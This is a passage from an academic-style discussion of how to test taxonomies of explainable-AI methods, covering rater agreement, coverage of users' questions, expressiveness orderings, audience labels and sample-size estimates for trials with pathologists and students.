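A low kappa would mean that the instructions don't define expressiveness well enough. The test could also fail for one kind of method even if the overall kappa looks acceptable, for example if most disagreements were about prototypes.

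A high kappa can also be misleading, because raters could agree perfectly by looking only at modality, calling every picture "low" and every sentence "high". Kaplan and colleagues look for overlap between classes by checking whether one implies another. In their example, a taxonomy of mugs, "espresso" implies "small". To reveal whether raters are relying on modality, the 40 methods should include verbal rules that state no relations and pictures that show a contrast between classes.

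Discussion among a taxonomy's designers can't replace independent ratings. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) sorts goals such as trust and fairness on three axes. Its authors, from computer science and philosophy, discussed their disagreements and went back to the sources until they agreed. This probably improved the classification, but it doesn't show whether a newcomer would classify the goals the same way.

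### Coverage of users' questions

Every question users ask should have a place in the taxonomy. Kaplan and colleagues measure *completeness* as the share of an object's relevant features that at least one class covers. For example, if a portable cup has four relevant features and the mug taxonomy covers all but the closable lid, completeness is 3/4.

The same measure works with questions instead of features. The question bank by Liao and colleagues covered 124 of the 170 questions from their interviews, a completeness of 0.73. Without the 22 product-specific questions, completeness would be 124/148, or 0.84.

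Finzel's axes describe explanations, so to test her scheme against user needs, researchers would collect questions from pathologists, students and other users and look for methods in the scheme that could answer each one. The scheme would have no place for "How often is this classifier right?", though many lay people in Jin's study wanted to know this. Finzel could fairly reply that accuracy is outside her scheme because it is not a reason for a decision. She should then state this limit, so that hospitals know to provide accuracy figures separately.

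A taxonomy may also put questions that need different explanations in the same class. "Why pT3?" and "Why pT3 and not pT2?" both concern a single decision, and a picture or a sentence could answer either. An ordinary heatmap and a contrastive one are both local and visual, and both could count as low in expressiveness on a three-step scale, but only the contrastive heatmap is made for the second question. In the terms of Kaplan and colleagues, such a class lacks *lucidity* because it matches more than one feature, which suggests that the class is too coarse. A dimension for the type of question would separate the two heatmaps.

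Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar found gaps of this kind in an existing taxonomy of evaluation criteria. According to Stumpf and colleagues, the taxonomy concentrated on technical properties and left out or poorly defined criteria such as trust, reliance, mental effort and the joint performance of people and AI. A designer who collects questions only from AI researchers could easily produce similar gaps.

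### Ordering by what people can answer

If a form of explanation ranks higher in expressiveness, people should be able to answer more kinds of question about a model with it. Researchers could test this on a network whose reasons they know, such as one trained on coloured blocks. They would explain the same decisions to three groups, using a heatmap for one, a rule for another and a dialogue for the third.

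Participants would then answer several kinds of question:

- where the evidence is in the picture
- which property of it mattered, such as its colour
- whether the arrangement of the parts mattered
- whether something's absence mattered
- how the network would label a new picture

"Cannot tell" has to be one of the possible answers, because people often infer more than an explanation supports.

The questions also have to be about the network. In his Dagstuhl talk, Speith distinguished between understanding the explanation, the output and the model. "Which block is red on the heatmap?" only tests whether someone can read the explanation, while "Would the label change if the two blocks swapped places?" tests whether they understand the model.

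Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both how well people think they understand and how well they actually do, since overconfident people may rely on a system too much. The ordering test should count only correct answers. Otherwise a form of explanation could rank higher because it makes people feel well informed.

They also advise researchers to analyse each question separately instead of only adding up the correct answers. Suppose people with the rule can answer four of the five kinds of question, and people with the heatmap can answer only the fifth, which asks where the evidence is. The rule gets the higher total, but it can't replace the heatmap for a pathologist who needs to find the spot on a large scan.

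In a true ranking, each form of explanation can answer every question that the forms below it can, plus at least one more kind. The dialogue might meet this condition because it includes both rules and pictures, provided that the pictures also show where the evidence is. If rules and heatmaps each answer questions that the other can't, the scheme should list what each is good for instead of ranking them.

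The order could also fail because readers miss part of an explanation. A rule may state that no tumour touches fat, and students may overlook the "no". The rule would still be logically more expressive, but a hospital could not use its rank to predict how much staff will learn from it.

### Predicting who benefits

An audience label is a prediction that the recommended form will help that audience more than some other form would. Predictions from different schemes can conflict. Speith suggests that surrogate models are for people with a solid background in machine learning, whereas Finzel thinks that novices in medicine can learn from verbal rules. If the pT3 rule comes from a surrogate, Finzel's view favours showing it to medical students and Speith's does not. Neither tested this, but researchers could do so in a trial.

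The trial has to use the same measure of success for both audiences. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* lists responsible use, acceptance and usability as design goals for AI novices, and performance for data experts. If researchers measured how much students like a rule and how accurately pathologists work with it, they couldn't tell which group benefited more. Staging accuracy would suit both groups, as long as the researchers report it separately for scans the AI got right and scans it got wrong. The novices also have to be new to pathology, not just to AI.

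Suppose the scheme recommends heatmaps for pathologists, and the trial compares heatmaps with rules for pathologists and students. If both groups do better with heatmaps by the same amount, heatmaps are the better form, but the audience label adds nothing. The label is right only if the advantage of heatmaps is larger for pathologists, and wrong if it is larger for students.

### What the trial would cost

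If each person gives one answer, the number of people needed in each of two groups is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The shares of correct answers in the two groups are p₁ and p₂. The value z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 to a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The squared sum is about 7.85. To detect a difference between 80% and 70% correct, a trial needs

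7.85 · (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.1² ≈ 290

people per group.

This covers only one audience. To support the label "for experts", researchers also have to show that novices don't gain as much. Suppose experts get 80% right with the recommended form and 70% with the other, and novices get 70% right with either. The trial now has four groups, and it has to compare the experts' gain of ten points with the novices' gain of zero. Random variation in all four groups contributes to the uncertainty:

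7.85 · (0.16 + 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.21) / 0.1² ≈ 620

That is 620 people in each group, or 2,480 in total, half of them experts. Prinster's X-ray trial, one of the larger ones with physicians, had 220 participants.

A trial could be smaller if the two audiences needed opposite forms. If novices did ten points worse with the experts' form, the two effects would differ by 20 points, and about 145 people per group would be enough to detect that difference. Showing the benefit for each audience separately would still take 290 per group.

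Researchers can greatly reduce these numbers by giving each person several cases. Ten answers from one person are worth less than one answer from each of ten people, because a skilled pathologist tends to do well on all her scans. If ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person and m is the number of cases each person sees, the number of people needed becomes

n · (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

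The table uses a correlation of 0.1, which is an assumption that a pilot study would have to check.

| Cases per person | People per group, one audience | People per group, experts against novices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 620 |
| 5 | 81 | 174 |
| 10 | 55 | 118 |
| 20 | 42 | 90 |

Going from one case to ten reduces the required sample far more than going from ten to twenty. Even with unlimited cases, the trial would need about 29 or 62 people per group. With a correlation of 0.3, ten cases would reduce the 620 only to about 230.

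Studying over-reliance requires more participants, because only the cases with wrong advice count. If the AI is wrong on two of ten scans, each person provides two relevant answers, and detecting a difference between 80% and 70% correct on those scans takes about 160 people per group instead of 55.

The formula also treats all scans as interchangeable, but the benefit of an explanation can vary a lot from case to case, as it did between the broken rib and the collapsed lung in Prinster's trial. If everyone sees the same ten scans, adding more people won't show whether the result holds for other scans. Drawing each person's scans from a large pool is better.

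Researchers need even fewer participants if each person uses both forms on different scans, because differences in skill between people then largely cancel out. With ten scans each and the same correlation, about 112 experts and 112 novices would be enough for the comparison between audiences, instead of 236 of each. This assumes that everyone in an audience benefits equally and that using one form doesn't affect how people use the other. The second assumption is plausible for pathologists checking labels, but it fails for students learning to stage tumours, because a student who has read the pT3 rule can still apply it when she gets a heatmap.

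Hospitals could run the four tests in stages. Independent ratings need only two people and a set of instructions, so they should come before any trial. If the raters can't agree which methods are highly expressive, researchers don't yet know which order to test. Kaplan and colleagues likewise leave user studies until after the structural checks because of the effort involved. They also require a full new evaluation after every change to a taxonomy.

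### Does a taxonomy have to be true?

One objection is that a taxonomy is only a sorting aid, so it needs to be convenient but can't be true or false. Nickerson and colleagues give this some support, since they follow the view that taxonomies have no truth value and aim for useful ones, not "correct" ones. They also consider a stricter requirement, that knowing an object's class should let people infer some of its other properties, but reject it as a general rule because, in their view, even the Linnaean classification of living things doesn't meet it. On this account, Finzel's scheme succeeds if it helps readers find their way around the field, and a trial with hundreds of pathologists would be irrelevant.

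The objection is reasonable for the choice of axes, since no experiment can show that explanations "really" have three dimensions instead of nine. It also applies to the order of expressiveness if "more expressive" only means that a form can state more relations. But if the order is meant to predict what people will learn, it can be wrong.

A taxonomy's audience labels can be wrong however it sorts explanations. A mushroom guide may sort species by shape or by spore colour, whichever its readers find easier, but if it marks a species as edible, that claim is true or false either way. The label "suitable for medical students" is also true or false, depending on whether students stage tumours better with that form of explanation.

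If the labels are only suggestions, as a defender could argue, the scheme could present them as hypotheses. Its summary table could have another column to record whether anyone has tested each match between method and audience, on what task and with what result. Designers could then correct a single label after a trial without rebuilding the axes. Until such results exist, wide use of the scheme would be weak evidence for its labels, since hospitals might follow them only because they had no better guide.
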